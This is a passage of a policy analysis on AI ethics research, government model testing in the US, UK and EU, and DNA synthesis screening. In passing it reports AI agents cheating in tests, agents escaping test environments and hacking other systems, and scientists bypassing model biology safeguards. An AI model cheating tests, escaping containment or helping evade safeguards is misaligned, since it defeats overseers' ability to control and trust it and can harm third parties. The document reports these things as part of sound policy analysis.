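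Outsiders had great difficulty testing the model. *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains that Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, first asked the agency for information in October 2021, and that the agency refused this and other requests over the next three years. But a supervisory body that had examined the model in 2018 released the data the agency had withheld. The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, of whom 5,082 were picked by the model and 1,047 at random by the agency.

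The random sample showed how often different groups made mistakes in their applications. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistakes, it was 2.4 times as likely to flag those with a foreign background as those with a Swedish background. It was also more than three times as likely to flag those without a university degree as those with one, and those with below-median incomes as those with above-median incomes.

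Much of Lighthouse Reports' method came from ethics research. After a 2016 dispute over risk scores in American courts, academics proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and Lighthouse tested the Swedish data against six. Several academics, including the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, reviewed parts of the work. The choice of definition matters because the definitions can conflict. When the model flagged people with a foreign background, it was right 1.2 times as often as when it flagged people with a Swedish background, so by precision alone, people with a Swedish background would count as disadvantaged. By Lighthouse's calculation, the model would have passed the agency's own fairness procedure. The first step of that procedure was so lenient that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed it.

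Lighthouse and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published their findings on November 27, 2024. Amnesty International called the same day for the agency to stop using such systems (*Sweden*, 2024). In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection. In its letter notifying the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, IMY gave the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons. According to IMY, the agency replied on September 5 that it had withdrawn the model just over a month earlier.

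The agency, however, told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model so that it could check whether the model complied with the European Union's new AI law. It said it had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now report absences and it expects those data to be fairly accurate. The new law and the new data may have mattered more than the criticism. But the agency had rejected its supervisory body's finding of unequal treatment in 2018 and kept the model, so the publicity and the inspection probably had some effect. IMY closed the case because the model was no longer in use, so its decision gives other agencies little guidance on whether a similar model would be legal.

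The correction took a long time. Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that a Swedish committee had warned about "citizen profiling" in 2016 and that the agency's own data protection officer had questioned the system's legality in 2020. A slow future may leave enough time for this kind of correction, at least if the harm is reversible. But the correction also required a freedom-of-information law, a supervisory body that had kept the right data, and a regulator willing to open a case. Ethics researchers supplied the tests but had no control over these other conditions.

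### When the system becomes fairer

Finding bias in a system doesn't always lead to its withdrawal. In March 2026 Essex Police in England paused its use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Academics had found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than members of other ethnic groups, as Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. By March 20 the force had updated the software and revised its policies, and was preparing to resume, according to *BBC* (2026), a summary of the broadcaster's report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

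Meanwhile, police use of live facial recognition was expanding. In January the home secretary had said the number of camera vans would rise from 10 to 50, according to This Is The Coast's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. London's Metropolitan Police plans to mount cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, SC Media reported in *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). More than 470,000 people passed the cameras in an earlier six-month trial in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests.

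The Essex study may have made the cameras fairer, but it also gave the police a better answer to their critics. This is a problem for anyone who expects bias research to cover an easy-alignment future, because a government that wants to identify everyone at a protest would find a facial recognition system more useful if it recognized all faces equally well.

Some advocates object to the use itself. Big Brother Watch wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using facial recognition until Parliament passes a law on it. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recommends that all states prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. These demands concern both who directs a system and how accurately it works, but they need a legislature to act, whereas a police force can fix a biased algorithm by itself and has a reason to do so.

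### Who pays for ethics research

Total funding for the field is hard to establish because university salaries support much of the research and do not appear in lists of grants. The largest recent commitment comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that launched on October 14, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). Its members, which include the Ford, Mellon and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation lists the arts, labor, democracy, education and security among the subjects the coalition supports.

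Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety work in 2025. The gap in research funding is probably wider, because Humanity AI's money also supports journalism, civic education and the arts.

The money has also come slowly so far. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports the first results seven months after the launch, with $8 million in grants and another $10 million set aside for an open call. According to Causeartist (2026), the AI Now Institute and the DAIR Institute, two research groups critical of the AI industry, received $500,000 each. That might pay a few researchers at a small institute for a year or two, but it would not pay for continuous checks on the models that every welfare agency uses.

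The foundations have their own reasons for giving, so their funding would continue even if Coefficient Giving stopped working on AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a group that includes supporters of the humanities, equitable technology and work against inequality. None of the large safety funders belongs to it.

### Why ethics researchers reject the leftover role

Many ethics researchers would say that the safety community has chosen its priorities badly. They argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from harms that people already suffer, especially people in marginalized groups, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. The idea of a division of labor obscures this disagreement, because it makes ethics research sound like the work left over after the safety community has chosen its priorities.

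In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, takes long-term risks seriously. But they object that "superintelligence" gets outsized attention while capable models already urgently need governance. In their view, people who treat superintelligence as inevitable ask how to align the AI systems that are coming instead of asking which systems society wants. They also think this focus suits AI companies, which can appear responsible by funding research on distant dangers while avoiding accountability for present ones.

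AI ethics researchers also criticize expected-value reasoning. If a calculation counts every future generation, even a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now, and the probabilities are only personal guesses. This is a serious objection to some arguments for working on extinction risk. It is a weaker objection to choosing work by leverage, which can favor a neglected problem over a crowded one even when counting only people alive today. But the leverage argument also depends on guessed probabilities.

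Researchers can also forecast that powerful AI is coming without assuming that nobody can stop it. Many safety researchers make the forecast because they want governments to intervene. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also discusses autocracies that use AI, a subject close to AlgorithmWatch's concern with imbalances of power. Müller and Spielkamp, who criticize the paper, acknowledge this in a note, but they complain that it leaves out environmental damage.

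Müller and Spielkamp also propose a different route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations weaken democracies until they cannot coordinate to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a collapse caused by misaligned AI, and think the safety community neglects it because long causal chains are hard to model. They concede that the claim about neglect needs more research. Each link in the chain also needs evidence, since democracies have survived many rights violations. But if the chain is right, work on a benefits model in Sweden protects the institutions that would later have to respond to a pandemic or a coup.

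Whichever side is right, the disagreement weakens the case for relying on ethics researchers to fill gaps. They choose subjects by their own view of what matters, and safety funders' wish to spend less on biological weapons gives them no reason to study the subject. Funding also remains a source of resentment. Müller and Spielkamp complain that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety, a figure they took from a 2023 post. Open Philanthropy's successor now commits more than that in a single year.

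### How much of the three futures the field covers

Ethics research covers part of what matters in a slow future. It studies what happens when agencies, employers and police forces hand decisions to software, and who is accountable. The table suggests that few of its papers deal with mass unemployment or with the loss of skills that people would need if the software failed. Its work on surveillance and on corporate capture of regulation is relevant to easy-alignment futures, but its largest body of work is about whether systems treat groups equally, and a dictator could still use a system that does.

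AI ethics research relies on expertise, publicity and modest amounts of money. These can be enough when a regulator has the power to act and researchers can get the data. In Sweden, they were not enough for several years. A company or a secretive police agency may also be harder to examine than a welfare office with a supervisory body. In Britain, an internal government assessment in February 2024 found disparities in a model that checks claims for Universal Credit, the country's main welfare payment. The public learned of the finding through a freedom-of-information request, according to Computer Weekly.

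The field's motive seems likely to last, because its researchers and campaigners object to discrimination on principle and most of them don't need customers or a particular government's approval. That matters more now that AI companies publish less on bias and the British government's AI institute has dropped the subject from its remit. Foundations could change their priorities when the five-year pledge ends, but many of the researchers have university posts.

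The best achievement of AI ethics research is its independence from AI safety. The field has its own conferences, funders and reasons for doing the work. Roytburg and Miller regret the separation, but it is good evidence that ethics research would continue without the safety community. The two fields might notice more shared problems if they worked together, but ethics research would become less independent if that cooperation came to rely on safety grants.

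The share of outside effort that counts as coverage, f, could plausibly be near one half for discrimination in automated decisions. It is much lower for the loss of human skills and close to zero for misuse. If all ethics research counted as outside effort against misuse, and labels were proportional to spending, f for misuse would be about 0.008 (33 of 4,140 labels). It would be lower still for weapons, which have no separate category on the ethics list. Safety funders who want to leave weapons and hacking to others would need to look for that work in governments and companies.

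## Government testing of AI models for hacking and weapons risks

Ethics researchers publish little on weapons or hacking, so a safety funder who leaves those subjects to others is relying mostly on governments and on the AI companies' own research. Only governments can prosecute people, block exports, and draw on classified knowledge of weapons and past cyberattacks. Since 2023 the American and British governments have also had small technical teams that examine new AI models, sometimes before their public release.

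### The American testing center

The US AI Safety Institute opened in 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the safety institute's mandate toward national security and foreign AI in June 2025. The safety institute then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had a third name, CAISSI, whose last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

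According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center currently leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but fraud isn't listed. It also compares American systems with foreign ones and looks for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system. The center is also supposed to oppose foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome, although its own findings could justify regulation.

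IFP explains that a model's performance depends on the software around it, so evaluators have to try different setups to find out what it can do. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because it may have solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question had a mistake in it. Developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. When a model refuses to help, evaluators learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.

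All of this testing depends on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the early ones, which gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also allow testing in classified settings. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

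Neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to act on the results. The July 2026 Transformer article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the center as having some of the best technical staff in Washington but little influence over what happens to the models it tests.

### How much money the center has

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center gets $10 million a year, while IFP puts the budget at about $15 million. Both figures are correct. Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal 2026, and IFP adds half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund that was spread over 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so the lower figure is the better guide to what the center could count on by November.

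IFP's much larger figure of $84 million is an estimate of what the center needs to carry out the tasks the administration gave it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan. IFP estimated the staff required for each task, at about $350,000 a year per technical employee. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, and running tests and monitoring the field another $13.7 million. The rest would pay for recruiting experts, sharing findings, computing, contracts and support staff. Some of the assigned tasks, such as promoting American standards abroad, have little to do with misuse, so a center that worked only on dangerous abilities might need less.

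| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation from Congress for 2026 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan |
| $20 million | The amount in the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited center that runs basic tests |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a center that can do everything in the plan |
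| $100 million | The amount in a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act |

IFP was arguing for more money, but Britain's spending suggests that IFP's estimate is reasonable, because the most it considers necessary is about what that much smaller country already spends. The Associated Press reports that the American center gets about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. Transformer gives a ratio of almost six to one but puts the American budget at $15 million, which implies nearly the same British total.

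### Mythos Preview and the official response

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and limited access to selected organizations that could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was less clear how much better the model had become at finding them.

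According to IFP, officials had more than a year of warning that such abilities were coming but were still largely unprepared. The White House quickly put together a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and other critical systems, still didn't have access to the model.

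On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it let them return on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The department's testing center seems to have tested the model only days before the withdrawal, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

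This episode makes it harder to judge whether the government is equipped to handle misuse. The government had people who understood the model and the legal power to take it off the market, but the officials who used that power do not appear to have relied on those people.

### The June order and the August framework

Between the release of Mythos Preview and the export controls, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, works with other agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and a threshold for that ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold, and the NSA's director decides. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before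 other trusted partners receive the model. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can fix their weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. AI agents had broken into real companies a few weeks earlier. But after the export controls in June, a developer might reasonably doubt that it is free to decline the tests, and Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

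Another part of the order may matter more for defense, because patching software helps protect against attackers even if they use a foreign model that no American agency tested before release. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute patches. It also directs CISA to make security tools more available to organizations like rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

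However, agencies have to carry out the order with their existing budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in 2027. The research service also warns that the review could miss dangers if major developers stay out, if the threshold covers too few models or if 30 days is too short.

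The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the process. It also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since attackers could learn from a detailed hacking test and developers could train their models to pass it. Those reasons are much weaker for the criteria for deciding which companies get early access to a powerful model.

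The order's largest omission is biology, which it never mentions. It also covers only some crime. Prosecutors must give priority to people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use AI during a break-in to commit another crime. Cloning a grandson's voice to persuade his grandmother to wire money is still illegal, but it isn't a priority under the order because it doesn't involve breaking into or damaging a computer.

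The government acts fastest on AI when its own secrets are at stake. In early December 2026, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced no pause, though they had restricted access to their findings. The companies had said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public, so the NSA asked for a pause well before any visible harm.

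### Closer to the White House

In April the White House removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

In June the administration told the center to stop publishing its findings. In a letter that month, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked two White House officials to let it publish where possible. Budd argued that outside researchers build on the center's work and that its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so the halt was not total. But the Associated Press still said in November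 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

Its chain of command also changed. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

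Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal gives this concern some basis, because it suggests that the White House's opinion of one company influenced who would test all of them. The halt to publication makes any changes to findings harder for outsiders to notice.

Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the center's leaders should be nearer to the decisions, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Mythos affair supports this view, because the center did its tests and the people in charge mostly ignored them.

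Both sides could be right, because a center can gain influence over officials while losing its freedom to contradict them in public. For a safety funder deciding what to leave to the government, the loss of freedom matters more. If the center's findings are secret, nobody outside can tell whether it missed something. The AI Security and Innovation Act would help a little by writing the center's role into law, making it harder for a later administration to abolish.

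### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain also took "safety" out of its institute's name on February 14, 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would keep working on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but drop bias and freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

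Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that his department was handling bias through other programs. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them. So the institute kept some interest in loss of control. The American center's mission statement doesn't mention loss of control, although the center has published work on AI agents that cheat in tests.

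In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, experts including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data, voiced concern about the change. Their concern looks more justified since July 2026, when a new government under Andy Burnham broke up the department that Kyle had said would deal with bias. The department's programs may survive elsewhere, but its breakup shows how easily a subject can end up with no public body responsible for it after one body hands it to another.

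The same reorganization moved the AI Security Institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. This puts Britain's institute close to the head of government too, but it has kept a public role. A minister told the House of Lords in June that it was one of a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Transformer found that Anthropic's published documentation for those models, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The American center may have reported its discoveries privately, but the comparison still suggests that companies take the British work seriously.

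Like the American center, the institute can't order a company to do anything. Its influence comes partly from its leaders' connections to government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

The government also promised the institute an extra £120 million ($161 million) in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a £415 million set of security programs, which also included £130 million for cyber defense and £165 million for biosecurity. The biosecurity funding includes £100 million for a new national AI biosecurity laboratory. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will also supply up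 to £200 million in resources for the laboratory. That could be twice the public contribution, which would be uncomfortable if the laboratory had to criticize the companies' models.

More money for testing would not solve every problem. In a May 2026 debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's tests had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualized images. Testing before release can show what a model can do, but the company still decides what to allow after release. In the same debate, a minister cited new powers to apply the law on illegal content to chatbots it had not covered. Those powers could do more about this kind of harm than more testing would.

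### The European Commission's legal powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has legal authority that the American and British testers lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

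The Commission may soon make its first major use of these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think that the law doesn't cover such testing because it has an exemption for research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could not punish a company for a dangerous experiment with a model, even though it could punish the company for a dangerous product that uses the same model.

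Regulators also need expertise to use their legal power well. Founders Pledge found that regulators had the authority to test advanced models but couldn't yet test for the right risks. The Commission and the American center have nearly opposite weaknesses, and each would benefit from the other's strengths.

### Hacking, weapons and fraud

Hacking gets the best coverage of the dangers these bodies examine. The American government finished a testing framework about four months after Mythos Preview. The motive should last under any president, because hostile states attack government networks every day and banks want protection too. The NSA also had its own budget and staff long before anyone gave grants for AI safety. However, there is no new money for this work, and the tests are voluntary. Even so, it seems plausible that about half of government spending on AI and hacking counts as coverage,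 which would put f near 0.5.

Governments have less motive to test AI models for biological weapons risks than for hacking risks. Several companies had already added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, but the American order a year later did not cover biology. A likely reason is that officials can see hacking incidents, while nobody has yet traced an epidemic to a chatbot. If governments wait for an incident before they act, they will be too late to prevent the first one, and biological weapons are the only danger in this group whose first incident could kill millions.

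The government is also less equipped to test for biological weapons risks. The American center lists biosecurity among its subjects, but IFP expects it to need help from the Energy and Homeland Security departments to build the tests. Better tests would not be enough, because a model's advice is only one step toward a weapon, and controls on ordering DNA deal with another. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the safeguards on the most widely used chatbots did not reliably prevent them from giving help that could be useful in an attack.

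Testing for weapons risks is also less independent of the safety community. Paul Christiano, the American center's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and few people outside the safety community and the companies have comparable experience. The government pays his salary, so the work wouldn't stop if safety funders left, but it might become harder to find a successor with similar experience. For biological weapons, f is probably well below one half in the United States. It could be higher in Britain once the new laboratory is running.

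Fraud and other everyday crime get the least attention from the American testers. CAISI's list omits them, and the June order covers them only when they involve breaking into a computer. Britain gives them more attention through its criminal misuse team and its new powers over chatbots. Police forces and banks everywhere also fight fraud, so some work on the problem happens outside model testing. This gap may be acceptable to a funder who cares mainly about permanent damage to civilization, which fraud is unlikely to cause, but less so to one who cares about people losing their savings now.

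National security bodies are also poor protection against misuse by the state itself. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum requires that these systems be controllable and operate within the law. But in an easy-alignment future, controllability is also what would let a government use them to watch its opponents or carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. The NSA can judge whether a model would help a foreign hacker, but it has much less reason to ask what its own government might do with it.

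## DNA synthesis screening in the United States

A chatbot's advice on making a pathogen is of little use to someone who can't get the materials. One of the most important materials is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online from companies that make it to order. A government can therefore reduce biological misuse without testing or restricting AI models, by requiring those companies to screen orders and customers. American officials have worked on such screening since 2010, so their record shows how national security bodies respond to a danger when they have plenty of time.

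### Checking the order and the customer

DNA synthesis companies screen orders before shipping them. They compare the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, they can ask questions, refuse the order or alert the authorities. They also keep records, which help investigators trace suspicious DNA to a buyer. Manufacturers can build similar checks into benchtop synthesizers, which let laboratories make their own DNA.

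In IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio argues for concentrating on DNA. With research partners, it assessed more than 200 other points where someone might block a biological attack, including ordinary laboratory equipment, and found none as promising. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and an order for part of the smallpox genome reveals much more about a buyer than an order for pipettes does. The market is also small enough to regulate. About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union.

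Many of these companies still don't screen, or do it badly. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Experts disputed its methods, but according to IFP's guide, several unpublished studies reached the same general conclusion.

Cost is part of the reason. Free software makes comparing sequences cheap, but checking customers takes staff time. The guide cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. Even a small expense is hard to justify commercially, because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and if someone did, investigators might never identify the supplier. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) warned that the market favors companies that skip screening to save money. Society as a whole gets most of the benefit of screening.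 The guide gives an estimate that every £1 spent on mandatory screening in Britain would prevent £3.50 in pandemic damage.

Screening by only a few companies may achieve very little. For the guide, Sentinel and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modeled an attacker who may give up, get caught or try again with another supplier. In the model, raising the share of screening companies from 10 to 20 percent barely helped, but the benefit rose quickly after 50 or 60 percent. The guide sets a target of more than 80 percent by 2030 rather than 100 percent, because an attacker who can't tell which companies screen risks an investigation with any order.

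The guide compares this uncertainty to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where it became available, though fewer than 2 percent of cars had it. The comparison is imperfect, since in the guide's own model such low coverage would do almost nothing to stop a biological attack.

If the model is right, screening is an exception to the usual argument that additional work is worth less in a crowded field. A grant that helps raise coverage from 50 to 70 percent would be worth more because others had already raised it to 50. The exact percentages deserve little trust, because the model depends on guesses about how attackers behave and the people who built it campaign for mandatory screening.

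### How much AI helps a novice

AI makes screening more important if it gives people knowledge that once took years of training to acquire. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit, but it is better evidence about novices than a test that only asks a model questions, because a person with correct instructions may still fail to carry them out in the laboratory.

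Companies have released much stronger models since then. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its assessments don't show how the novices in the trial would have done with them.

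The safeguards on AI models are not a dependable barrier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that working scientists had bypassed the biology safeguards on its models. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant any harm, but others may be able to do the same. Screening DNA orders can still stop someone who has already obtained dangerous advice from a model.

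AI could also make screening less effective. The Congressional Research Service cites a NIST warning that current screening tools might not detect some dangerous sequences designed by AI. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write on Sentinel's behalf that many screening systems may need updates to cope with AI agents. The guide still treats wider coverage as more urgent, because attackers don't need AI to get past companies that don't screen orders.

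### Sixteen years from guidance to enforcement

In 2002 microbiologists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that a person could build a virus without a sample of it. Private groups responded before the government did. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how these groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2009 DNA suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen orders voluntarily.

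The Department of Health and Human Services followed on October 13, 2010, with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. Companies could ignore the guidance without penalty. The department revised it in 2023 but kept it voluntary, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the department's preparedness office.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI led the government to tie screening to research money. The White House released the resulting framework on April 29, 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed the framework. Recipients had until April 2025 to comply. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security estimated that about 75 percent of life sciences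 research had federal funding, so the government could influence much of the market without a new law.

By then Biden was out of office, and President Trump had rescinded the AI order. On May 5, 2025, Trump signed an order on biological research that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. On June 24, 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to the head of the office to ask whether a new framework existed. In July the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether the White House had revised or replaced the old one. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the August 2025 deadline.

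For a year and a half, a supplier that had paid to comply with the 2024 framework could not know whether its customers would still need it to comply. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* points out that the administration's AI Action Plan called screening a critical safeguard. Officials were attentive to the danger throughout this period but did not produce a settled rule.

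### The new policy and its gaps

The White House's National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires everyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes these terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

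To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers with simulated attacks, whereas the earlier system relied on companies' assurances. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorized, except for limited offline use.

A university that violates these rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

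The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it easier to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy puts the responsibility on DNA suppliers and their customers, not on AI developers.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes three biosecurity experts on the US move from voluntary to verified screening. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy but thinks it leaves a gap by exempting the shortest sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to replace or buy back. She would also like more money for vaccines and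 hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

The policy's direct reach outside the United States is limited. Even mandates in the United States, China and the European Union would cover only about 70 percent of gene-length suppliers, short of the guide's target. But foreign companies want American customers. Sentinel spoke with a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

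### The bill in Congress and the June letter

A Senate bill would close the largest domestic gap. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, cosponsored it. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, give NIST a place to test new biosecurity tools, and require a review of the government's existing powers. According to AEI, it would apply to every company that sells to American customers and would provide for audits and simulated attacks.

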